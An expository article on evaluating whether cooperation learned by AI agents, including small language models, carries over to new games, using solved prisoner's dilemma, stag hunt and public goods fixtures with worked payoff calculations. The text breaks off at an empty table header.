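# Testing whether learned cooperation carries over to new games: test environments with known answers

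## What is being tested, and the games used to test it

Tests of learned cooperation measure whether an artificial agent that has learned to cooperate in one situation also acts well in another. Researchers often train such agents on small games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each player picks an action and receives points. At least one action is prosocial, meaning that it gives the other players more points, sometimes while leaving the player who picks it with fewer. Small games suit testing because an experimenter can work out the best way to play before any agent plays, compare the agent's moves with that answer, then change the rules or the partner and compare again.

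Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained one agent of this kind. They had Gemma 2, a small language model with two billion parameters, play the prisoner's dilemma (a game in which betraying the other player always scores more points in a single round than cooperating) many times against a simple program. After each round they rewarded the model with the sum of both players' points. The trained model cooperated in practically every round, whatever its partner had done the round before. This is the right way to play under that reward, because mutual cooperation gives the largest total.

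It is less clear what the model had learned. It may have learned to pick whichever action makes the total largest, to follow a habit of cooperating that happens to work in this game, or to output "action1", the name that the prompt gave to cooperation. All three produce the same moves in the training game, so further play there can't distinguish them, but changing the game can. In a game where the total is largest when both players choose the action labelled "defect", a model that maximises the total would defect and a model with a cooperative habit would not. Swapping the names of the two actions would show whether the model had only learned to output a name.

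### Policies, rewards and partners

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. In the experiment just described, the model saw the payoff table and both players' moves in the previous round. Its policy for that game therefore consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible combination of moves in the previous round.

A reward is a number that the agent receives after it acts. In reinforcement learning the agent tries actions, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that actions which brought more reward become more likely. The reward need not equal the agent's own points. Tennant and colleagues also trained models on their own points alone, and others on a moral rule: a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner who had cooperated the round before, and otherwise nothing. (All versions carried a penalty of 6 for any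 output that was not one of the two permitted actions.)

The choice of reward determines which play counts as correct. Under the moral rule, a model whose partner has just defected loses nothing whichever action it takes, so many policies earn a perfect score, whereas only mutual cooperation earns one when the reward is the players' combined payoff. A tester who reports that an agent "played correctly" therefore needs to specify which reward was used.

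The partner matters just as much. A fixed partner, such as the simple program above, follows a policy that was written or frozen before the test and does not learn during it. Tennant and colleagues also trained pairs of models against each other. This is harder to score because each model's partner keeps changing, and the best reply may change with it.

### From known-answer tests to learned behaviour

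The practice of checking a system against an answer prepared beforehand comes from software. A test case pairs an input with the output a correct program would give, and a fixture is the set of conditions held constant so that anyone can repeat the test. Cryptographers test ciphers the same way, by running an implementation on a fixed key and message and comparing the result with a published value.

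One such comparison can be enough for a routine self-test. According to a comment in Android KVM's *fips140 selftests*, which check cryptographic code under a US government standard, the standard requires only one test vector (a prepared input with its output) per algorithm, and the vector can come from any implementation known to be good. Even in cryptography, this alone is weak evidence. NIST, the US standards institute, published known-answer vectors for the AES cipher as an informal check and warned that they do not replace formal validation.

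A single test vector is good evidence that a cipher works, because a faulty cipher is very unlikely to produce a long string of correct bits by accident. An agent choosing between two actions at random, however, will pick the right one half the time. A longer run of correct moves rules out luck, but the agent may still be following a habit or a button's name, either of which gives the correct move every time until the game changes. The tester also can't check the policy against a specification, because it came from training rather than a written procedure, and more training can alter it. Testing learned behaviour therefore requires several environments, chosen so that the rival explanations predict different moves.

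A known-answer fixture is a fixed test environment whose best strategy, or set of acceptable strategies, someone has worked out before testing any agent. Its answer key lists the correct strategies, often necessarily more than one, along with the objective and the partner for which they are correct. A viable strategy earns close to the best attainable result under the stated objective and does not leave the agent badly exploited by the partners in the test. There appears to be no standard suite of known-answer fixtures for cooperation, at least under that name, so a reader has to piece the practice together from separate works on games and learning agents.

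### Four games

Three of the games have two players, each with two actions. In each cell of the table, the first number is the first player's payoff and the second is the second player's.

| What the players do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Coordination game with "defect" best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 5 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
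| First defects, second cooperates | 5, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

The prisoner's dilemma payoffs come from *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026). A player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator (traditionally called the temptation), 3 for mutual cooperation (the reward), 1 for mutual defection (the punishment), and 0 for cooperating with a defector. A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators would get 3 each. A game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do so is called a social dilemma. Tennant and colleagues set the temptation at 4 instead of 5, which keeps the payoffs in the same order but makes defection somewhat less attractive.

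The other two columns come from the games on which Tennant and colleagues tested their trained models. The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. It is not a social dilemma in the sense just given, because a player whose partner cooperates gets 4 by cooperating and only 3 by defecting. Players may still defect if they doubt their partner, because a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. With these payoffs, cooperating is the better choice in a single round only if the partner is more likely than not to cooperate.

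In the coordination game in the last column, the players want to match, and matching on "defect" earns four times as many points as matching on "cooperate". Because "defect" is the action that helps everybody here, the game is a useful check on an agent that has attached value to a label or to a position in the payoff table. The correct move still depends on the partner. Against a partner who picks at random, "defect" earns 2 points a round on average and "cooperate" earns half a point, but against one who always plays "cooperate", the agent does best by playing "cooperate" too.

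The public goods game extends the social dilemma to a group. Each of N players starts with an endowment e and puts some amount c of it into a common pool. The pool is worth r times what went in, and all players share it equally, so that a player ends the round with

e − c + (r/N) × (the sum of all contributions).

Hu, Jiang and colleagues ran this game in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) with r = 3 and ten players, who each started with ten tokens. Each token put in the pool returns 0.3 to the player who gave it and 2.7 to the other nine together. Every player ends the first round with 30 tokens if everyone gives everything, and with 10 if nobody gives. A player who gives nothing while the other nine give everything ends with 37, and a player who gives everything while the others give nothing ends with 3. The game is a social dilemma whenever r is above 1, so the group gains from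 contributions, and r/N is below 1, so the contributor loses.

That reasoning applies to a single round with a fresh endowment. Hu and colleagues let players carry their wealth from one round to the next, which can change the answer. Suppose the nine others always contribute everything they have. A token given now costs the giver 0.7 but leaves the others 2.7 richer, and when they put all of that into the pool in the next round, it returns 0.81 to the giver. With a round still to play, a purely selfish player would therefore do better to give, which is listed as the wrong choice in an answer key for the one-round game.

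### Repeated play

Most of the tests repeat the game, so players can respond to what others did. The discount factor, a number from 0 to 1, is how much a payoff in the next round counts relative to one now. It can also be read as the chance that the game continues for another round. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told their language model that there was a 70% chance of at least one more round, a discount factor of 0.7. Three points in every round are then worth 3 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.49 × 3 + ..., or 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10. The experimenters ran each game for thirty rounds, but the model did not know this, so it seems fair to judge its choices by the odds it was given.

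A best response is the policy that earns a player the most against a given partner. The table lists four fixed partners that recur in this literature. For each, it gives the best response of a player who cares only about its own points, in the prisoner's dilemma above with a discount factor of 0.7.

| Partner | How it plays | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | Defect throughout |
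| Always defect | Defects in every round | Defect throughout |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move | Cooperate throughout |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for ever | Cooperate throughout |

Cooperating with tit-for-tat and grim trigger scores higher than defecting if the player gives enough weight to future rounds, because both strategies punish a defection by more than the two points it gains. A player with a discount factor near zero would defect against all four.

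The answers in the table apply to a player who knows its partner's strategy. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not reveal this to their model, which had to infer it from a record of up to ten past rounds. As they point out, grim trigger behaves exactly like always cooperate until somebody defects. An agent that has cooperated from the start therefore cannot distinguish the two, although it should defect against always cooperate and keep cooperating with grim trigger. It could find out only by defecting, and a grim trigger partner would then never cooperate again. An agent that keeps cooperating with an always-cooperate partner loses points by the table but may have judged its evidence sensibly, so a good answer key has to specify what the agent could have known.

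When both players learn, or when a tester wants an answer that does not depend on one chosen partner, game theorists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. When the game is repeated with a discount factor of 0.7, two players who both use tit-for-tat are in equilibrium, as are two who both use grim trigger and two who always defect, but the defectors earn only a third as much per round as the others. Playing an equilibrium strategy is therefore a poor definition of successful cooperation, and the answer key must also specify which outcomes are good enough.

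### Discovery, retention and transfer

A finding that an agent "learned to cooperate" may answer any of three separate questions.

Discovery is finding a viable strategy in training. A test of discovery checks whether a given learning method, starting from a given agent, arrives at a strategy on the answer key. Language models are harder to test because their pretraining data includes text about the famous games, so good play might be recall. To guard against this, Tennant and colleagues left the words "prisoner's dilemma", "cooperate" and "defect" out of their training prompt and called the moves "action1" and "action2".

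Retention means that a model still plays a viable strategy after further training or a change of partner. Further reinforcement learning can replace a policy that earlier reinforcement learning produced. Tennant and colleagues trained a model for 500 episodes with its own points as the reward, then for 500 with a moral reward, to see whether it would unlearn selfish play. Reversing the order would test how well cooperation holds up after the reward for it is removed.

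Transfer means playing the right strategy in a game the agent did not train on. The new game may differ only slightly, such as in the names of the actions, or it may have different payoffs, as in the stag hunt and the coordination game above. Hu and colleagues instead changed the other players. Their language models first played ten rounds in fixed groups, some of which included programs that always contributed everything. They then played a single round with nine strangers and no record of past contributions.

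It matters which question an experiment addresses, because the new setting may require a different strategy. An agent that keeps cooperating unconditionally in the coordination game has retained its behaviour but failed to transfer its competence. An agent that plays badly in a new game may never have found a viable strategy in the old one, so a transfer test means little unless the tester has first checked that it did.

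Researchers differ on which kind of test can best answer these questions. Some favour small games with computed answers, because these make it clear when a move is wrong. Others put agents into richer simulated worlds with unfamiliar partners, because they think worthwhile cooperation must hold up with partners and in situations that can't be reduced to a payoff table. Others test the abilities and dispositions behind cooperation, such as understanding what a partner wants or keeping a promise, since the same cooperative move can have very different causes.

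## Working out the right answer before the test

A tester can call an agent's play a failure only after working out the right play. This is the main argument for using games small enough to solve, because cooperative moves alone can mislead. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, trained a simple learning program to earn points for itself against grim trigger. Each round gave 6 points for defecting against a cooperator, 4 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. In one run they set the discount factor at 0.2, so later rounds counted for little, and the program learned to cooperate. This was the wrong answer, because cooperating for ever is worth 4/(1 − 0.2) = 5, while defecting from the start earns 6 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 6.25.

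Knowing the right answer also helped Usui and Ueda find out why their program hadn't learned to defect. The program used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. After each move, it shifted the estimate a fifth of the way towards what it observed. A grim trigger partner never cooperates again after a defection, so the program could defect against a cooperating partner only once per game. It therefore corrected its estimate for that move once and left it far too low. When Usui and Ueda made the partner pick the wrong action 1% of the time, mutual cooperation could return after a defection. The program then had enough chances to correct the estimate, and it learned to defect.

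The opposite mistake is to blame an agent for defecting when defection is correct. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates that with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with grim trigger is at least as good as defecting only if the discount factor is at least 1/2. At 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection 5.67. At 0.6, cooperation is worth 7.5 and defection 6.5. An experimenter who sees defection at 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has measured a property of the game and learned little about the training method. In a large simulated world, nobody knows these values, so if agents stop cooperating, their training may have failed or defection may have been the correct choice.

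### Stating the objective

The right answer in a test depends on the objective. Three objectives recur in this literature: maximizing the agent's own points, maximizing the sum of both players' points, and obeying a norm, such as not defecting on a partner who cooperated in the previous round. For example, suppose the partner always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting earns the agent 5 points a round rather than 3, but cooperating gives the two players a total of 6 rather than 5, and the norm requires it after the first round.

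- An agent that cares about its own points should defect in every round, for 5 points instead of 3.
- An agent that cares about the sum should cooperate in every round, because mutual cooperation produces 6 points and one-sided defection only 5.
- An agent that follows the norm must cooperate from the second round on. In the first round the partner has no previous move, so either action is correct.

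If the objective is the sum of both players' points, the right answer against a partner that always defects is to cooperate. Cooperating produces 5 points, all of them the partner's, while defecting produces 2. The best policy for the group therefore leaves the agent with nothing and fails the definition of a viable strategy, which requires that the agent not be badly exploited. A tester who uses this objective has to decide beforehand whether to include such a partner in the test.

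The norm permits some play that was probably not intended. Suppose an agent alternates between defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat, starting with defection. Tit-for-tat copies each move one round late, so it cooperates when the agent defects and defects when the agent cooperates. Each of the agent's later defections therefore comes just after the partner has defected, and the norm allows it. This agent takes 5 points from its partner every second round and would have no moral regret as Tennant and colleagues define it (the highest moral reward available minus the reward received).

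### Reducing the game to a one-player problem

Once the objective is settled, the tester chooses a partner with a fixed policy, which makes the partner part of the agent's environment. The past can then affect future payoffs only through what the partner remembers. Tit-for-tat remembers the agent's last move, so the game has two states, one in which the partner is about to cooperate and one in which it is about to defect. Grim trigger also has two, depending on whether anyone has defected yet. A partner that always cooperates has one. With several fixed partners, the numbers of states multiply, so nine two-state partners can be in 512 combinations.

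Mathematicians call such a one-player problem a Markov decision process. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2000) note in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* that every such problem has an optimal policy that involves no randomness and depends only on the current state. The tester can therefore ignore the infinitely many policies that randomise or use a longer history, and list the rest. Against tit-for-tat there are two states and two actions, which makes four policies.

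### Tit-for-tat, worked in full

Write d for the discount factor, and keep the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit-for-tat opens by cooperating.

An agent that always cooperates gets 3 in every round, for a total of 3 + 3d + 3d² + ... = 3/(1 − d). An agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each round after that, for a total of 5 + d/(1 − d). An agent that defects when the partner is about to cooperate, and cooperates when the partner is about to defect, gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5 + 5d² + 5d⁴ + ... = 5/(1 − d²). The remaining policy cooperates when the partner is about to cooperate and defects when the partner is about to defect. Since it never provokes a defection, it makes the same moves as the agent that always cooperates.

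| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.21 | Always defect |
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.95 | Alternate |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.81 | Alternate |
| 0.7 | 10.00 | 7.33 | 9.80 | Always cooperate |
| 0.8 | 15.00 | 9.00 | 13.89 | Always cooperate |

Comparing the totals shows where the best policy changes. Defecting throughout beats alternating when 5 + d/(1 − d) is larger than 5/(1 − d²). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d² and simplifying gives 1 + d > 5d, which holds for d below 1/4. Alternating beats cooperating throughout when 5/(1 − d²) is larger than 3/(1 − d), which simplifies to 5 > 3(1 + d), or d below 2/3. The correct answer is therefore constant defection for d below 1/4, alternation for d between 1/4 and 2/3, and constant cooperation for d above 2/3. At exactly 1/4 or 2/3, two policies tie and both are correct.

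A tester who compares only constant cooperation with constant defection will miss the middle range. That comparison gives a single threshold at 1/2, the same as for grim trigger, so the tester would mark cooperation as correct at 0.6, where alternation earns more. Garrido-Merchán attributes the difference between the two partners to the length of the punishment. Tit-for-tat punishes a defection for one round and then forgives an agent that has gone back to cooperating, so an agent must be more patient to find defection unprofitable.

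The thresholds also depend on the payoffs. Let T be the temptation payoff, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff for cooperating alone. Usui and Ueda give the lower threshold as (P − S)/(T − P) and the upper one as (T − R)/(R − S), provided that T + S is larger than R + P. With the temptation of 4 that Tennant and colleagues used, T + S equals R + P, both formulas give 1/3, and the range in which alternation is best disappears. Lowering the temptation from 5 to 4 therefore moves the threshold for cooperation from 2/3 to 1/3, so two prisoner's dilemma experiments can have different correct answers at the same discount factor.

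Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a 70% chance of continuing the game, which is just above the 2/3 threshold for cooperation. Cooperation is the right answer, but only by a small margin. Alternating earns 98% as much, and defecting once and then always cooperating earns 99%. Alternating is therefore arguably a viable strategy here, even though half its moves differ from the best policy's. A discount factor of 0.9 widens the gap, with cooperating earning 30 points and alternating 26.3.

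### Value iteration

Listing policies soon becomes impractical because, with two actions, each new state doubles the number of policies. Value iteration gets the same answer without a list. It first finds the agent's best action if only one round remained, uses the result to find the best action with two rounds left, and continues until the values stop changing. The table shows this calculation for tit-for-tat at a discount factor of 0.6. Each entry is the points from the present round plus 0.6 times the best value available from the next state.

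| Rounds left | Partner about to cooperate: cooperate / defect | Partner about to defect: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / **5** | 0 / **1** |
| 2 | **6** / 5.6 | **3** / 1.6 |
| 3 | 6.6 / **6.8** | **3.6** / 2.8 |
| 4 | 7.08 / **7.16** | **4.08** / 3.16 |
| No end | 7.69 / **7.81** | **4.69** / 3.81 |

For example, with two rounds left and a partner about to cooperate, cooperating earns 3 now and leads to a position worth 5, for a total of 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6. The last row matches Garrido-Merchán's calculation for this case, and its best moves are those of the alternating policy. The table also gives the right move in situations a perfect player would never reach. The tester needs these moves to know how real agents should recover from their mistakes.

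Both methods assume that the agent can see the state. An agent that couldn't remember its own last move would not know what tit-for-tat was about to do, and could not alternate. At a discount factor of 0.6, always cooperating would earn it 7.5, but cooperating with probability 5/6 would earn slightly more, 7.54. A best policy without randomness is therefore guaranteed only when the agent has enough information, so the answer key has to reflect what the agent in the test observes.

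### Rewards given one move at a time

The number of rounds in an experiment does not determine the discount factor. If the training procedure credits each move only with the points from the same round, the learner is solving the game with d = 0, even if it plays thousands of rounds in a row.

This affects how to interpret a result from Tennant and colleagues, whose selfish models, rewarded for their own points, learned to defect against tit-for-tat. With a temptation payoff of 4, defecting is the best response only if the discount factor is below 1/3. They define the reward for a move as the points from that round. If training gave a move no credit for points from later rounds, the models were solving a one-round problem, and defecting was the right answer. If training did credit later points, with a discount factor well above 1/3, the models missed a better strategy and their defection counts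 as a failure.

For the models rewarded with the sum of both players' points, cooperation is correct at every discount factor, because it raises the sum from 4 to 6 when the partner cooperates and from 2 to 4 when the partner defects. A selfish agent would also cooperate with tit-for-tat if it gave enough weight to future points, so part of the contrast between the selfish and the prosocial models may come from how much weight the training gave to those points.

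### A known last round

Now suppose the game has exactly ten rounds, the agent knows this, and all rounds count equally. A selfish agent defects in the last round because its opponent can't retaliate afterwards. Against tit-for-tat, this is the only change to the best policy. Defecting in round nine as well would gain 2 points in that round but lose 4 in the last, because tit-for-tat would then defect instead of cooperating. The best policy is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 32 points, compared with 30 for always cooperating and 14 for always defecting.

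The answer is different if the partner is another selfish player who also knows when the game ends. Both will defect in the last round whatever has happened before. Nothing they do in the ninth round can then affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. They end with 10 points each. An agent that cooperates for nine rounds is therefore playing almost perfectly against tit-for-tat but badly against this partner. An answer key that lists only "ten rounds, selfish objective" is incomplete because the right answer also depends on the partner.

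A last round changes the answer key only for an agent that can tell when it has reached that round. An agent that sees only the previous round's moves cannot count rounds. Even agents that could count may not use that ability. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models on repeated games of fixed length and report in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that games of random length made no difference in practice. This is evidence about how learners behave, but the correct play in a game of known length still ends in a defection.

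### When both players learn

The one-player method doesn't work when the partner is also learning. The right answer then has to come from equilibria, and repeated games have too many of them to single one out. According to the folk theorem, roughly, if players are patient enough, almost any division of points that gives each player more than the others could force on them is the outcome of some equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, that includes 3 points a round for each player, but also, as Garrido-Merchán calculates, an average of 4.3 for one player and 1.01 for the other. A reader who learns only that two agents "reached an equilibrium" therefore knows almost nothing about whether they cooperated well.

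One way to shorten the list is to restrict what the players can remember. Usui and Ueda considered every non-random strategy that looks only at the previous round. There are four possible combinations of moves to respond to, and hence sixteen strategies. They asked which of these is a best response to itself in every situation. Three qualified, each under its own conditions:

- Always defect qualifies at any discount factor.
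- Grim trigger qualifies if the discount factor is above (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 with the payoffs used here.
- Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good result (5 or 3 points) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). It needs a discount factor above (T − R)/(R − P).

With a temptation of 5, that last threshold is 1. No discount factor in an endless game can exceed 1, so win-stay, lose-shift is never on the list. With a temptation of 4, the threshold drops to 1/2, and the strategy qualifies for a wide range of games.

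Tit-for-tat is missing, although two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium when the discount factor is at least 2/3. The two statements use different standards. If both players start by cooperating, neither can gain by switching to another strategy. But if one of them has just defected, two tit-for-tat players would take turns defecting for ever, and a patient player would do better to leave one defection unpunished and return to cooperation. The answer key should specify whether a strategy must be a best response only on the path that the players normally follow or also after a deviation from it.

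A tester who knows which strategies are stable still doesn't know which ones a given learner will reach. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes two Q-learners that move from mutual defection to win-stay, lose-shift under certain assumptions. In its simulations, dropping any one of three of these assumptions prevented this change.

A game can have several right answers even when the players share every payoff. Peshkin and colleagues discuss a game in which the first player chooses between a safe 5 points for both players and a second stage. In the second stage, each player picks *a* or *b*, and both get 10 if they match and lose 10 if they don't. Matching on either action is equally good. If two agents learn separately and one settles on *a* and the other on *b*, each has learned part of an optimal solution, but both lose 10. An answer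 key for two learners therefore has to list pairs of policies. The game also has inferior equilibria. If the second player picks *a* between a quarter and three quarters of the time, the first player does best to take the safe 5, and the second player then never reaches the stage where favoring one action more strongly would help.

For two learners, then, the answer key is a set of equilibria. Garrido-Merchán mentions total welfare, fairness and resistance to exploitation as criteria for choosing among them, and points out that none of these comes from the idea of equilibrium itself. Choosing a criterion means deciding what the test is for, and it seems best to do that before seeing which equilibrium the agents reach.

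### Rare mistakes

Two tit-for-tat players do much worse if they occasionally make the wrong move by mistake. One mistake during mutual cooperation starts a series of alternating defections, in which the players average 2.5 points. The next mistake may restore cooperation or may bring mutual defection, which lasts until there is another mistake. Over a long enough period, the players spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternation. Their average is (3 + 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points, compared with 3 when neither makes mistakes.

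This long-run figure does not depend on how rare the mistakes are, as long as they happen at all. Rarer mistakes only make it take longer to reach. Two players flipping coins would average the same. In a test of thirty rounds the effect is smaller but still matters, because if each player errs 1% of the time, about 45% of games will contain at least one mistake. Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover much faster. After a single mistake they both defect once and then go back to cooperating, though with a temptation payoff of 5 each could gain by exploiting the other.

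Mistakes can change the correct policy as well as the score. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat but chooses the wrong action with probability e, and the other player makes no errors. Solving the two-state problem again shows that constant cooperation beats alternation only if the discount factor d is above (2 − e)/(3 − 6e). This threshold is 2/3 with no errors, as before, and rises to 0.72 with errors in 5% of rounds. At a discount factor of 0.7, the correct policy switches from cooperating to alternating once the partner errs in slightly more than 3% of rounds. A tester who adds noise to make a test environment more realistic should therefore solve it again.

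### Public goods

The same method gives the right answer for group games. In a single round of the public goods game with N players and a multiplier of r, each token a player gives changes that player's own payoff by r/N − 1 and the group's total payoff by r − 1. The signs of these two numbers determine the answer.

If r is below 1, nobody should contribute under either objective. With ten players and r = 0.5, for example, a token put in the pool returns only half a token to the whole group, including 0.05 to the giver. If r is between 1 and N, the game is a social dilemma, because a selfish player should give nothing and a player who wants the largest total should give everything. If r is above N, giving is best for the giver too. With ten players and r = 12, each token returns 1.2 to the player who gave it, so withholding is an error under either objective. At r = 1, a contribution moves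 tokens between players without changing the total, so any amount is correct for a player who wants the largest total. At r = N, each token returns exactly one token to the giver, so any amount is correct for a selfish player.

These thresholds help a tester distinguish an agent that responds to the rules of the game from one that repeats a learned habit. An agent that always gives will fail when r is below 1, and one that never gives will fail when r is above N. The tester can also keep r fixed and change the group size. With r = 3, selfish players should contribute nothing in a group of ten and everything in a group of two. Contributing half the endowment is wrong under either objective, except at that objective's threshold, because each token has the same effect as the one before.

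Repetition changes a selfish player's best choice here, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the other players contribute everything until someone withholds, and nothing from then on. With ten players, an endowment of ten tokens and r = 3, full contribution earns a player 30 tokens a round, while withholding earns 37 once and 10 a round afterwards. Contributing is better if the discount factor is above 7/27, or about 0.26. The general threshold is (N − r)/(r(N − 1)). It falls from 1 when r = 1 to 0 when r = N, so a selfish player needs less patience as the pool becomes more productive.

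### Keys for larger games

Solvable games are tiny, which limits what these tests can show. A game with two buttons and a payoff table leaves out most of what makes cooperation difficult, such as working out what others want or reaching an agreement in words. An agent could therefore pass every test in this section and still be useless in a negotiation.

Exact methods work on somewhat larger games than the examples suggest. A partner that responds to the last ten rounds of both players' moves can be in about a million states. Such a game has too many policies to list, but a computer can easily run value iteration on it. Another option is a planner, a program that looks ahead by trying out sequences of moves in a simulation of the game and the partner. Because later rounds count for less, looking ahead a limited distance is often enough. With payoffs between 0 and 5 and a discount factor of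 0.7, everything after the twentieth round is worth less than 0.014 points in total. A planner that checks all of the roughly one million sequences of twenty moves against a predictable partner can therefore find the best attainable score to within 0.014 points. This guarantee requires a perfect simulation and a complete search. Neither is realistic in a world with images or free conversation, and a planner that samples only some of the possibilities can miss the best one.

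For such worlds, a tester can instead train a best response by freezing the partner and training a new agent to score as highly as possible against it. The result serves as an approximate answer key. Piche and colleagues do this with frozen language models as partners, including in a game where the players exchange messages before dividing coins. The new agent's score is certainly attainable, so if it is clearly higher than the tested agent's, the tested agent was not playing optimally.

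The reverse inference is much weaker, because training that finds nothing better may have stopped searching too early. Peshkin and colleagues prove that their own training method, which improves policies by small steps, can settle at any strict equilibrium (one where each player would lose by changing strategy alone), including an inferior one. In a game small enough to check, the program that Usui and Ueda trained as a best response to grim trigger would have been a wrong answer key. A good result against a few trained opponents also doesn't rule out a more damaging opponent. Piche and colleagues say that they tested robustness by experiment and offer no worst-case guarantee, which they consider hard even to define for games where the players' interests partly coincide. A tester who relies on a trained best response can at least repeat the training from several starting points, and first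 run the same procedure on a solved game to see whether it recovers the known answer.

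## Building a suite from solved games

A single solved game can't show why an agent plays it correctly. The agent may have compared its options, but it may also be acting out of habit or responding to an action's name. The tester can distinguish these explanations by changing the game or the partner. Suppose an agent cooperates with tit-for-tat at a discount factor of 0.9, where cooperating is the best strategy. Renaming the actions doesn't change the best strategy, so a competent agent should keep cooperating. It should switch to defection if the tester replaces tit-for-tat with a partner that always cooperates, because defecting is then best.

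Unless noted otherwise, the examples in this section use the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agent aims to maximize its own points, and it knows the discount factor and the partner's strategy.

### Changes that leave the answer alone

The simplest change is to rename the two actions or list them in a different order. Another is to multiply every payoff by the same positive number. With payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0, cooperating with tit-for-tat is worth 300 instead of 30 and defecting is worth 140 instead of 14, so the ranking stays the same. Adding the same number to every payoff also keeps the ranking the same, as long as the players can't affect how long the game lasts.

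Scaling works only if the tester scales every part of the agent's intended objective. Suppose the objective is the agent's own points minus a penalty of 3 for defecting on a partner who cooperated in the previous round. Defecting on an unconditional cooperator gains 2 points a round, so the penalty makes it a mistake. If the tester multiplies the points by ten but not the penalty, defecting gains 20 points and becomes the right choice. Scaled payoffs are also best kept for agents that have finished training. Larger rewards can change how an agent learns, so training one from scratch on them tests the training method.

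A new cover story is riskier because it can change the agent's objective. The tester can present the same payoffs as two firms setting prices or two farmers sharing a well, but if the story is about two sisters dividing an inheritance, the agent might reasonably infer that it should care about both of them.

Even names can matter when players use them to coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game called Cat & Dog, in which Alice sees an animal and Bob can guess which it is or decline to guess. The pair earns 10 points for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, and earns half a point if Bob declines. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. If Bob doesn't know whether "on" means cat or dog, guessing earns nothing on average, while removing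 the wall guarantees a net 5. Strangers therefore do best by removing the wall, but partners who share a code can earn the full 10 by signalling.

Renaming the signals from "on" and "off" to "red" and "blue" changes no payoff, but Hayler and colleagues found that it changed how often several language models removed the wall. If the signals were called "cat" and "dog", however, Alice could reasonably expect Bob to understand them, and signalling would become the better choice. Renaming is therefore a safe control only if the partner's behaviour doesn't depend on the names, which is true of a fixed program.

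### Changes that flip the answer

The table gives four changes after which the agent should act differently.

| What changes | Best play before | Best play after |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5 (partner plays tit-for-tat) | Cooperate throughout | Alternate, starting with defection |
| Partner changes from tit-for-tat to always cooperate (discount factor 0.9) | Cooperate throughout | Defect throughout |
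| Public goods multiplier rises from 5 to 12 (ten players, one round) | Contribute nothing | Contribute everything |
| "action1" changes from cooperating to defecting (tit-for-tat, 0.9) | Output "action1" | Output "action2" |

The discount factor takes values on both sides of the 2/3 threshold worked out earlier, and the multiplier takes values on both sides of the number of players. Values well away from a threshold are best, because near a threshold the wrong strategy earns almost as much as the right one.

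Swapping the action labels is different from renaming the actions. Suppose an agent has only learned to output "action1". If the actions are renamed "A" and "B", its output will be invalid, and the tester may attribute the failure to formatting. But if "action1" now means defecting, the agent will make a legal move that is clearly wrong.

The changes that flip the correct answer depend on the agent's objective. For an agent that should maximise the sum of both players' points, cooperation is correct against every partner in this prisoner's dilemma, so changing the partner can't reveal whether the agent cooperates out of habit. The tester has to change the payoffs instead. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 7, defecting against an unconditional cooperator produces 7 points in total and mutual cooperation only 6, so the agent should defect. The tester can also use the coordination game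 in which both players do best by choosing "defect".

A tester can score the original and the altered game as a pair, which the agent passes only by getting both right. An agent that always makes the same move passes no pairs. In one-round games with two actions, an agent that flips a coin passes a quarter of the pairs and has about a one in a thousand chance of passing five in a row. Some single games also rule out both always cooperating and always defecting. Against tit-for-tat at a discount factor of exactly 0.5, each of those strategies earns 6 points, while alternating earns 6.67.

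### A panel of fixed partners

Changing the partner is useful enough as a test to justify preparing a standard set of partners. Four are easy to write as short programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that plays tit-for-tat and one that picks at random. The random partner exposes agents that respond to moves that carry no information. The table shows what three simple strategies earn against each partner at a discount factor of 0.9.

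| Partner | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
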